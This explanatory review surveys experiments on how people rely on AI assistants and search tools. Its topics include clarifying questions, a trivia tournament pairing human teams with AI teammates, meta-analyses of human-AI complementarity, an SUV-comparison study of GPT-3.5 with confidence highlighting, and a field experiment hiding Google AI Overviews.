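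Clicks are an imperfect guide even to what users want. Yin and colleagues found that people tended to click on the first suggestion, so they trained their preference model only on cases where the user had clicked on a later one. They also note that users often click on a suggestion because it is good enough, not because it is the best possible. Given two suggestions, the model identified the one the user had clicked in only 67.0% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could also put too much weight on style. When the researchers removed a penalty for unusual text, the system sometimes wrote badly formatted suggestions that scored highly without being useful.

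Besides measuring clicks, they had a language model and six human experts count how many suggestions in each group of three were useful, under guidelines that ruled out suggestions containing false information. The question about how Leschetizky composed after going blind should fail that test. But the experts rated the suggestions, not the answers users got after clicking on them. Min and colleagues' ratings of relevance and diversity have the same limit.

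Neither study measured whether people who saw suggestions got more correct answers than people who didn't. None of the studies described so far tests this for autocomplete, which offers to finish a query as the person types it, though other researchers may have tested it.

Results from Kim and colleagues indicate that a well-chosen suggestion might help people who share a model's error. When the model's answer was wrong, participants who gave the same answer wrote a follow-up question 33.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for those who disagreed. Clicking a question that challenged the answer would take less effort than writing one, but the experiment offered no suggested questions, so it can't show whether people who shared the error would click on one or change their minds.

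### Clarifying questions and time spent reviewing

Some assistants ask the user a clarifying question before they answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, which found that good clarifying questions improved people's search performance and poor ones hindered it. The 2026 experiment looked at what happens after the questions, when the assistant's response may contain an error.

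In one study, 180 people each faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half the participants answered two clarifying questions before each response, and the other half got the response straight away. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference the participant had not yet stated. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and a clarifying question could ask whether the participant would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it.

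The researchers prepared the responses in advance, at about 200 words each. Each participant saw three responses, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. In the lock example, a faulty response recommended self-installation, as the participant had asked, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants either accepted each response unchanged or marked paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant. At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked whether the participant had noticed it.

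| Measure | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Same, for correct responses only | 75.5 s | 53.3 s | Yes |
| Responses on which participants opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
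| Errors named in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Errors participants later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |

People who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the response, whether or not it was correct. They also spent an average of 60.4 seconds on the page where they decided what to change, compared with 81.0 seconds for the others. They felt less need to double-check the response and thought the assistant understood them better, although their general trust in it was about the same.

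Both measures of error detection were lower after clarifying questions, but neither difference was statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues think there may be a small effect that would take a larger sample to measure. Participants' answers about whether they had noticed the error also depend on memory and honesty, since they gave them after the researchers had pointed it out.

People who had answered the questions named the error less often when it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered (23% of the time) than when it was in the part no question had covered (37%). They also accepted 60% of the responses with an error in a covered part, compared with 43% of those with an error in the uncovered part. A participant who saw their preference for self-installation in the response may have felt that this part was settled and not gone back to the deadline.

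Some of the extra acceptance was justified. Responses in the clarifying-question group followed the preferences participants had just stated, while the other group got options chosen at random, so people who had answered the questions had less reason to ask for changes. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of responses to 11%. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty responses was similar in both groups, at 22 percentage points without the questions and 24 with them. People seem to have become more willing to accept any response, without getting noticeably better or worse at telling good ones from bad.

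The experiment can't separate the effect of answering the questions from the effect of getting a more personal response. Participants had already thought about two of the three parts, which may have made the response quicker to read. A third group that answered the questions but got randomly chosen options would help distinguish these explanations.

The figures on source use don't show much about checking either. The faulty responses reported the facts in their sources accurately but broke a listed requirement, so participants could find the error without opening a source, by comparing the response with the list on the same screen. That comparison seldom reveals a factual error. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error. The researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people caught them, so the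 results may not apply to wrong answers in a search.

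## A trivia tournament in which human teams worked with AI teammates

Players in Cheater's Bowl could see the model's answer before settling on their own, so nobody could tell how much it had influenced them. In June 2025, a University of Maryland group that included Jordan Boyd-Graber, one of the Cheater's Bowl researchers, ran two trivia tournaments that avoided this problem. In one part, teams gave their own answer to a question, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. In another, they decided whether to let an AI teammate answer for them before seeing its answer. Gor and colleagues call the first kind of decision "adoption" and the second "delegation".

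One tournament took place in person and the other online. In total, 23 experienced players in nine teams played 24 matches. Some had competed for a year and others for more than seven, and several had appeared on national game shows.

The AI teammates came from a pool of 16 agents, programs that call one or more language models to produce an answer. Outside participants built the agents in a four-week open competition. Some agents sent a single prompt to one model, and others passed the question through as many as four models. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since surpassed all of the models used. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

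Teams took turns choosing two AIs before each round, starting with the lowest-scoring team. They knew the AIs only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had to judge them by how they played. In the in-person tournament, the AIs that teams chose early tended to score more bonus points (a correlation of 0.74). In the online tournament, the correlation was 0.43, which is not statistically significant with only eight AIs.

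### Questions that favour people or machines

The question writers tried to write questions that neither humans nor AIs could easily answer alone, but on which each could make up for the other's weaknesses. Of the bonus questions, 45% were harder for the humans, 11% were harder for the AIs, 18% were hard for both, and the other 26% were roughly balanced.

An earlier comparison had shown where the two sides differ. Gor, Zhou and colleagues, in *Do great minds think alike?*, compared about 30 AI systems with 20 human players or groups of players on roughly 3,000 Quizbowl entries. They modelled the chance of a correct answer as

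P(correct) = σ(r₁(s₁ − d₁) + … + r₅(s₅ − d₅))

Here s is the player's or system's skill in each of five areas, d is the question's difficulty in that area, and r is how much the area matters to the question, with the five r values adding to 1. The function σ turns the total into a probability. For example, suppose a question is 80% geography and 20% scientific reasoning. A player whose skill is one unit above the difficulty in geography and one unit below it in scientific reasoning gets a total of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which means a 65% chance of answering correctly.

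The largest language models made fewer errors than people on questions about specific names and facts. All the systems struggled with some questions that called for scientific reasoning or described their subject indirectly, but some people answered those questions well.

The tournament used questions chosen to draw on the different skills of people and AIs, which gave teams an unusually good chance of beating both their own first guesses and their AIs. People using a search tool don't get questions chosen to suit their skills and the tool's.

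### Letting an AI answer unseen

Each match had 20 rounds, and each round began with a tossup question. A moderator read clues aloud, hardest first, and any human or AI player could buzz in at any point. The first player to buzz had to answer at once, without talking to teammates. A correct answer earned ten points and a bonus question. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost the team five points, and nobody else on the team could answer.

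An AI that buzzes too early can therefore waste its team's only chance. Teams could mute an AI at the start of a match or after any round of play, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the match. They had to decide before hearing the next question or the AI's answer to it. A muted AI still gave suggestions on bonus questions, so a team that distrusted its timing could still use its knowledge.

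On one tossup, an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the moderator had only begun to describe a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI.

AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and humans on 20.0%. A correct buzz earned 10 points. If every wrong one lost 5, an AI buzz earned an average of 5.6 points (10 × 0.706 − 5 × 0.294) and a human buzz 7.0. A team could therefore score higher by muting an AI that earned points on average, if its teammates would have done better on the same questions.

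Gor and colleagues recorded whether the AIs were muted for 387 tossup responses, and they count each of these as a delegation decision. Teams muted an AI about 150 times. An AI's recent performance best predicted whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted AIs more on topics the AIs struggled with, such as music and spatial reasoning.

The researchers estimated how many tossup points each team would have scored with different muting choices. Eight of the nine teams did better than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout, and together they captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily. These estimates leave out the bonus questions that a correct buzz earns, each worth up to 30 points, so they may undervalue an AI that answers tossups well. The researchers also could not know whether a human would have got the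 question right if the AI had not answered.

Only 9% of mutes came at the best possible moment. 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. This is partly unavoidable, because teams usually learn that an AI is unreliable from its wrong answers. The remaining 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions, or about half a match. Gor and colleagues also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit their other figures. The early mutes could make the overall average only about 1.8 questions early (18% of 9.8), and the late mutes would reduce that.

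### Revising an answer after seeing two suggestions

A bonus question has three parts, each worth ten points. In one match, the second part asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team went through these steps:

1. The humans discussed the question without the AIs and agreed on "nitrogen". This guess didn't count towards their score, and nobody told them whether it was right.
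2. They saw a suggestion from each AI, with a confidence score and a short explanation. RodeRunner reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and suggested carbon with 93% confidence. Magicarp suggested nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained it clearly.
3. They could keep their guess, take either suggestion or come up with something new. They kept "nitrogen" and earned ten points.

Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the team could check both suggestions by counting. If they had followed the more confident AI, they would have been wrong.

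Across all 1,440 bonus decisions, the results were as follows:

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first guess | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs on each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one of the first guess and the two AI answers | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers were right nearly twice as often as the first guesses, and 22.3 percentage points more often than a randomly picked AI. They also beat the better AI chosen with hindsight, which no team could have done just by choosing between its AIs. By these measures, the teams achieved complementarity.

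The unscored first guess may understate how well the humans could have done alone, because teams knew that help was coming and had little reason to argue for long over a hard question. In about half of cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in the one they gave.

The AI figures may also be too low. A program graded the AIs' answers, while human judges checked answers more generally. If the program rejected some AI answers that people would accept, teams that adopted those answers would have seemed to improve on their AIs. This could help explain why the final score exceeded 81.2%, the share of questions for which anyone had proposed a right answer. Part of the difference is probably real, though, because teams sometimes found a new answer in discussion, and an AI's explanation could mention the right answer even when its guess was wrong.

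A more practical comparison would be with the best single agent. If that agent was right on about 80% of the questions, a team that always copied it might have scored almost as well as the real teams. Not every team could do this, because two opposing teams could never use the same agent.

### How often teams relied on the wrong answer

In the May 2026 version of the paper, over-reliance after a right first guess was 1.7%, and under-reliance after a wrong one was 3.9%. The abstract that Gor and colleagues published in conference proceedings that July gives 1.5% and 3.7%.

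The researchers had expected players to rely on the AIs too much, especially since the AIs were more accurate overall, and were surprised by how little they did, according to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, an article on the university's news site. Skilled players often trusted their own knowledge when an AI contradicted it, and they were often right.

The percentages correspond to about 11 cases of over-reliance out of 666 and 39 of under-reliance out of 998. These totals are inconsistent with the 1,440 decisions in the study. A first guess is either right or wrong, so the two groups can't overlap, yet they add up to 1,664. Gor and colleagues don't explain the difference.

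The totals also seem to include many cases in which over-reliance couldn't have happened. The two AIs agreed with each other in 421 of the 666 cases, and in most of those they must also have agreed with the team's right answer, so their answers couldn't have misled the team. In the 245 cases where the AIs gave different answers, over-reliance was 4.5%.

Under-reliance was probably also higher than 3.9%. In the table above, at least one AI had the right answer when the team didn't in 38.4% of decisions (81.2% − 42.8%), or about 553. If teams missed 39 of those, the rate would be about 7%. Elsewhere, Gor and colleagues report that teams adopted 94.4% of correct AI answers, which would put the rate at 5.6%. By any of these figures, teams were good at using correct suggestions.

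Teams adopted AI answers most readily when they had no answer of their own. Unsure teams adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. About 30 of the 39 missed corrections came from the 178 cases in which a team was confident but wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar result in an experiment that also showed people two suggested answers. On questions about long texts, participants seemed to override a correct suggestion because they had formed a strong opinion on first reading.

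If teams stuck to a guess because they had agreed on it first, that would have reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Every team answered first, so the tournament can't show how large either effect was. Playing in teams may also have mattered, because one player who knew the answer could object before the others accepted a bad suggestion, whereas a person searching alone has no teammate to object.

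### When an AI confirms a wrong answer

When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%, or 60.7% in Gor and colleagues' published abstract). Those 20 cases were about half of all the missed corrections in the tournament. Confident teams missed the right answer in 17 of 21 such cases, and unsure teams in 3 of 10.

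Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Agreement from an AI did make teams less likely to abandon wrong answers, but keeping a confirmed answer was usually the right choice. There were 245 cases in which a team was right at first and the AIs disagreed with each other. In at most 62 of these, neither AI agreed with the team, so in at least 183, one AI gave the team's correct answer and the other gave a different one. There were 31 cases in which one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI was right. So when a team and one AI disagreed with the other AI, and one side was right, the team's side was right at least 183 times out of 214, or 86%.

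A team with no other information should therefore have kept its answer. The teams did slightly better than if they had always done so. They avoided 11 of the 31 shared errors and wrongly abandoned only about 3 of the 604 right answers that at least one AI had confirmed. Telling them to be more suspicious of agreement might have helped them avoid some of the remaining 20 errors, but it could easily have led them to abandon more than 20 of the 604 right answers.

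One team in the online tournament avoided a wrong answer by comparing the AIs' explanations. Magicarp, one of the AIs, gave the same answer as the humans with 95% confidence, and another AI gave a different one with 80% confidence. The second AI's explanation cited the text of the question. A player said they trusted that citation more, and the team switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

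### When the AIs agree with each other

The opposite danger is that two AIs agree on a wrong answer and lead a team to abandon a right one. Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rose above 10% in this situation, but their breakdown shows 0% over-reliance in the 421 cases where a team started out right and the two AIs agreed. The closest figure is 12.9% (8 of 62 cases), for questions on which neither AI supported the team's right answer. If the 0% is correct, the two AIs gave different answers in all eight of those cases.

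Other experiments do show that agreement can mislead people. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AIs on predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Their two studies had 348 participants, who made their own prediction before seeing any advice. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five gave no further improvement. When the AIs largely agreed, people over-relied on them. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

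*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* isolates the effect more cleanly. Its 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with a system that assessed each car once from photos and once from its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the system's combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was correct, but participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more. Seeing that the assessments disagreed did not change their decisions.

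In the tournament, agreement between the two AIs was informative, so teams had good reason to use it. How informative it was would depend on how independent the AIs were. Six of the eight bonus systems that Gor and colleagues describe used GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini for at least part of the work. Two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and the players, who knew the agents by nickname, couldn't easily tell when this was likely.

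### What teams went by, and what predicted a right answer

One of the researchers, who had trivia tournament experience, watched video recordings and noted what teams mentioned when they revised an answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in Gor and colleagues' appendix, which differ slightly from those in their main text.

| What the team went by | Decisions | Final answer correct |
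|---|---|---|
| Both AIs gave the same answer | 375 | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| Nothing clear | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| A confidence score | 11 | 54.5% |

The 100% comes from how the researchers selected these 682 decisions and doesn't prove that two agreeing AIs are always right. They included a decision only if the team had revised its answer, and only if the team or at least one AI had started with the right one. This excluded cases where a team began with a wrong answer and both AIs agreed on another wrong answer. A team could therefore fail in the first row only by abandoning a right answer for a wrong one that both AIs gave, and no team did. This is further evidence against the claim that over-reliance exceeded 10% when the AIs agreed.

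The row for the players' own knowledge is more informative about what people contributed. Trivia players who can't recall a name may still recognise it when they see it, and can then check it against the clues. This may be why they could often pick the right suggestion for a question they had failed to answer.

Confidence scores were a poor guide, although teams seldom cited them, and the accuracy in the table is based on only 11 answers, 6 of them right. Gor and colleagues also report that when humans and AIs disagreed, choosing between their answers by the AIs' confidence worked about as well as chance. The agents produced their scores in different ways, so 93% from one and 87% from another weren't on the same scale. Even if each agent had been well calibrated on average, teams would have needed to know how it behaved on the type of question they faced.

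To find out what made explanations persuasive, the researchers measured 57 features of each one. A language model rated eight of these features, such as whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, and software calculated the rest, such as length and the presence of quotation marks. The researchers then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right, and how well it predicted which of two AIs the team would choose.

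Ratings of how well the AI understood the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, and ratings of how coherent its reasoning was did so 72% of the time. The best predictor of the team's choice was whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%), followed by how similar it was in meaning to the question (66%). Neither was a good predictor of whether the answer was right, since the AI can quote a clue and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

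Grounding in evidence, which meant citing specific clues from the question, was the only feature near the top of both lists. It predicted correctness 74% of the time. Explanations that cited such clues were also associated with 12% more switching away from wrong answers.

These percentages have different baselines. Someone choosing between two AIs at random would match the team's choice half the time, but always predicting "correct" would score about 59%, because the AIs were right 59.4% of the time. With 57 features, a few would also appear statistically significant by chance.

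The tournament also cannot show that grounding caused teams to switch. An AI may write a better-grounded explanation when the question is easier or its answer is clearly right, and the team might have switched anyway. Gor and colleagues acknowledge this and call for randomised experiments. Other researchers have since run such experiments on explanations in different settings.

### Learning over the rounds

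Teams seemed to get better at using their AIs. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. The share of bonus answers they got wrong fell from 28% to 18%. The gains were clearest on the hardest questions. Gor and colleagues argue that teams that accepted whatever an AI offered would have stayed near 50% when choosing between two, so these teams must have learned to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

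Teams may well have learned as they played, since they could see which AI buzzes were right and how well their AIs' suggestions worked out. But the tournament also changed as it went on. Each match had its own theme, and some themes suited people or AIs better than others. The later matches were knockout games, so weaker teams dropped out, and new drafting rules gave the remaining teams a better chance of getting the AIs they wanted. Comparing the same teams on similar questions, with the same AIs, would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

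Which teams gained most from their AIs is also hard to tell. Gor and colleagues report that middling teams had the best balance of errors, while one strong team relied on its AIs too little and one weak team relied on them too much. But there were only about 11 cases of over-reliance across nine teams, so one or two decisions could change that ranking.

### Why the teams beat their AIs when most pairs don't

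The result is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary, with a correction for small samples. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

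When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination of the two tended to beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that the analysis cites, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews, and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

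The tournament's AIs were stronger than its human teams, 59.4% to 42.8%, so by this pattern the teams should have scored below their AIs when working with them. The specially written questions and the unscored first guess probably explain some of the difference. The baseline also matters, because the teams' 81.7% with AI help is a large gain over a typical agent but perhaps a tiny one over the best. The teams also had two AIs to compare and could often recognise a right answer when they saw it, which is much harder for someone judging whether a review is fake.

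Feedback may be another reason. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 told participants, in at least some conditions, whether answers were right. When people got both feedback and explanations, human–AI teams tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. When people got explanations but no feedback, the teams did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). The tournament provided both feedback and explanations. But Berger and colleagues were comparing different studies, none of which had varied feedback experimentally.

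The general pattern still holds for newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, an arrangement closer to the tossups than to the bonus questions. Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) also found that combining people and AI did not guarantee better answers in conversational question answering, though one of their set-ups improved on the AI alone.

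A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps show what the tournament teams did well and how fragile it may be. That paper compares AI advice with a different procedure, in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. It gives the expected accuracy of a person with an AI adviser as

p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

Here p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the AI working alone. HR is how often the person accepts correct advice, and FAR is how often they accept wrong advice. The three terms cover questions that both get right, questions where the person keeps a correct answer despite wrong advice, and questions where the person accepts the AI's correction. The formula assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated.

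The tournament's figures are 42.8% for correct first guesses, 59.4% for a random AI's accuracy, 94.4% for accepting right answers, and 12.9% for giving up a right answer that neither AI backed. With these figures, the calculated team accuracy is 72.6%, well above the AI alone, even without a second AI to consult. The team loses some accuracy by rejecting some of the AI's right answers, but gains more by rejecting many of its wrong ones.

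If the AI were 95% accurate and the humans behaved the same way, the team's accuracy would be 93.8%, slightly worse than the AI alone. The team would have far fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject. In practice, people would probably rely more on an AI that was nearly always right. They would have to accept about 96.6% of its corrections to match its accuracy.

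## Search tools that answer directly: laboratory and field experiments

Unlike the tournament teams, people who use a search tool that answers directly usually have no first answer of their own, no second AI suggestion to compare and no teammates to argue with. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, ran two randomised experiments on this situation. In the first, people researched cars with either a language model or a traditional search engine. In the second, everyone used a language model, and some people saw a warning when the model's confidence in a number was low.

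### Choosing a delivery vehicle

The researchers recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined running a delivery service in a city, which would need a vehicle that holds a lot of packages and is easy to park. In each of five tasks, they therefore chose which of two SUVs had the higher ratio of cargo space to length. Cargo space meant the space behind the driver's seat with all the other seats folded down. Each task had one right answer, which a person could work out from the cargo space and length of each SUV.

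Some participants got a search engine that returned links and short descriptions from Bing. The others got a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and replied in sentences. It did not remember earlier questions, cite sources or search the web. Participants had to run at least one query per task and could run up to ten. The experiment took place in spring 2023. Unlike this tool, search assistants today usually retrieve pages before they answer and link to some of them.

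| Measure | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 min | 1.6 min |
| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Average complexity of a query (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Right choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Spatharioti and colleagues scored queries by content rather than word count, giving one point for each vehicle named, one for each measurement and one for asking about the ratio. "Jeep wrangler length" scores 2, while asking which of two named SUVs has the larger ratio of cargo space to length scores 5. People rarely ask search engines such questions. In Bing's records for the first half of 2022, 63% of searches for popular SUVs named one vehicle and no measurement, and fewer than one in 200 named two vehicles.

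People with the language model finished in about half the time. They didn't cut their queries by as much as one might expect, because many people with the search engine found a web page that already compared the two vehicles and didn't have to look up each measurement separately. On the first four tasks, which compared popular vehicles, the small difference in accuracy could easily have been due to chance.

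The statistics appear to cover only 80 of the 90 participants, 51 who used the language model and about 29 who used the search engine. If most of the missing participants had struggled with the search engine, its 93% on the last task would be somewhat too high, but this could hardly explain such a wide gap on that task.

### When the model gave the wrong measurement

The researchers chose the fifth task because they knew the model was likely to get it wrong. The model tended to report the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down, which made the SUV with more cargo space look like the one with less.

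Whether participants chose correctly depended entirely on the reply they got:

| Queries run | People who got a wrong reply | People who got a right reply |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | 7 |
| Two | 4 | 6 |
| Four or more | 0 | 11 |

All 27 people who got a wrong reply chose the wrong vehicle, and all 24 who got a right one chose the right vehicle. Nobody who got a wrong reply tried again with a question about one vehicle or one measurement. Most of the 23 people in the first row had pasted the question from the instructions, while the seven in the next cell tended to reword it. The 47% in the earlier table is therefore the tool's success rate with the wordings people used.

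The 11 people who ran four or more queries did well, but none of their queries produced a wrong reply, so they had no errors to catch. Breaking the question into smaller ones seems to have avoided the mistake.

At the end, participants rated how reliable the results were. The two groups gave almost the same rating, although more than half of those with the language model had just received a wrong answer. But some complained that the tool gave no sources, which made its replies hard to verify.

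The same result may not appear in other settings. The wrong answer always came last, after four tasks on which the tool had mostly been right, so people had some grounds for trusting it. They also earned a fixed $4, and a buyer spending their own money on a car would probably take more care. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought their job was to report what the tool said.

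The single hard task also says nothing about how often such errors come up, and the value of the tool depends on that. If *e* is the share of questions like the fifth one, average accuracy is

(1 − *e*) × accuracy on easy questions + *e* × accuracy on hard questions

In the experiment, one in five questions was hard (*e* = 0.2), which gives an overall accuracy of 85.6% with the language model and 92.4% with the search engine. At the same accuracy rates on easy and hard questions, the two tools would be equally accurate overall if about 6% of questions were hard. That figure may be too high, because the language model's three-point lead on easy questions may be due to chance. Without that lead, any share of hard questions would make its users less accurate overall than search engine users, though they would still save time.

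### Colouring the numbers the model was unsure of

In the second experiment, 120 people did three tasks of the same kind, all with a language model. The groups differed only in how the tool displayed the measurements in its replies. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers in red if the model's confidence in them was low and in green if it was high. A third group saw the red but no green.

The tool coloured each measurement according to the probability the model had given it. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or part of a number. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every possible one. The tool coloured a measurement green if its token's probability was above 50%, and red otherwise. In "47.2 cubic feet", it used the probability of "47". For a number below 1, such as 0.248, it used the probability of the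 digits after the decimal point. The experiment used the older GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't make these probabilities available for GPT-3.5.

The researchers also controlled when the model made mistakes by giving it the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. Participants who began that task by asking for the full comparison would probably get wrong numbers, which would be marked in red for those in the colour groups. A second query would draw on the true measurements.

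| Third task | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Either colour scheme at least doubled the share of right choices by prompting people to ask again. Among people with plain text who opened with a full comparison, only 2 of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question, whether the reply was right or wrong. Among people who saw colours, 5 of 24 followed up in the second task, when the reply was right, and 15 of 31 did in the third, when it was usually wrong. About half of this last group still accepted the first reply despite the warning.

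When the model was right, the colours did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but seeing both colours slowed people down. The paper's summary describes the highlighting as improving accuracy without affecting other outcomes. According to an appendix, though, people who saw both colours were slightly slower on the first two tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. People who saw only red were not clearly slower. Both colour groups also rated the experience lower on average, at 3.7 with both colours and 3.9 with red only, compared with 4.2 for plain text. These rating gaps could be due to chance, but with about 40 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest negative effect.

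Red only looks like the better choice on this evidence because it improved accuracy almost as much, with no clear sign that it slowed people down when the model was right.

A real tool would probably help less, because in this experiment the red numbers were usually wrong and the green ones usually right. A model may give a high probability to a wrong figure, such as the 4Runner's seats-up figure, if it has often seen that figure next to the words "cargo space", and the tool would then colour it green. Spatharioti and colleagues note that these probabilities don't necessarily match how often a model is correct, and that training a model on people's preferences can make the match worse. They also cite an experiment with programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the code a person was likely to change worked better than highlighting the code the model had found improbable.

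The second query was also more useful than it would normally be, because the researchers had supplied the right answer by then. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot the same question twice may get the same mistake twice, so they would need another source to check the number.

### Hiding AI Overviews for two weeks

The best-known tool of this kind is AI Overviews in Google Search. These are summaries written by one of Google's Gemini models, usually displayed above the search results whether or not the user wanted one. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, a preliminary draft dated April 2026, Agarwal and Sen tested what people do when these summaries are removed.

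They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific in January 2026. Everyone used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and had browsed actively over the previous 20 days. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. It randomly assigned them to three groups:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.
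- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

More than 95% of the people in the first two groups either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. They were also doing their own searches, not tasks set by a researcher, so the experiment comes much closer to everyday behaviour than the SUV study.

The first two groups made 70,132 searches, of which about 42% triggered an overview. The extension detected overviews even when it hid them, so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches that triggered one across both groups. The other searches served as a check, since the extension changed nothing about them.

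| Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites, searches with an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no outside click, same searches | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside sites, other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no outside click, other searches | 50% | 47% |

In an experiment that hid Google's AI overviews from one group, people who saw an overview clicked through to outside sites 38% less often than people who had it hidden. The groups differed only slightly on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the drop. The effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Hiding those raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding ones further down made no difference. However, Google chooses the position, so searches with an overview at the top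 may also differ in other ways from those with one further down. Older people and those more comfortable with AI tools reduced their clicks the most.

Overviews had no clear effect on how much people searched. Those who saw them made about 98 searches over the two weeks, and those who didn't made about 5 fewer. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 22 fewer searches to 12 more. The experiment therefore can't rule out that overviews lead people to search noticeably more, perhaps because searching feels easier.

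Overviews also did not make people happier with Google. At the end, both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. In the SUV experiment, however, people much preferred the language model. One possible reason is that the SUV tasks required a comparison and some arithmetic, whereas ordinary results are good enough for many everyday searches. Another is that each SUV participant had just used a single tool for the whole session, while people in the field experiment saw overviews in fewer than half of their searches.

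People sent to AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches for people who saw Google as usual. They also gave lower ratings, between 2.9 and 3.2 for the same three questions. Many uninstalled the extension or bypassed it. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because the people who stayed may not be typical.

### What a missing click means

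In the field experiment, people opened fewer sources when the results page had an overview. The count includes clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page, so the drop doesn't seem to be just a shift from the ordinary links to those inside the overview.

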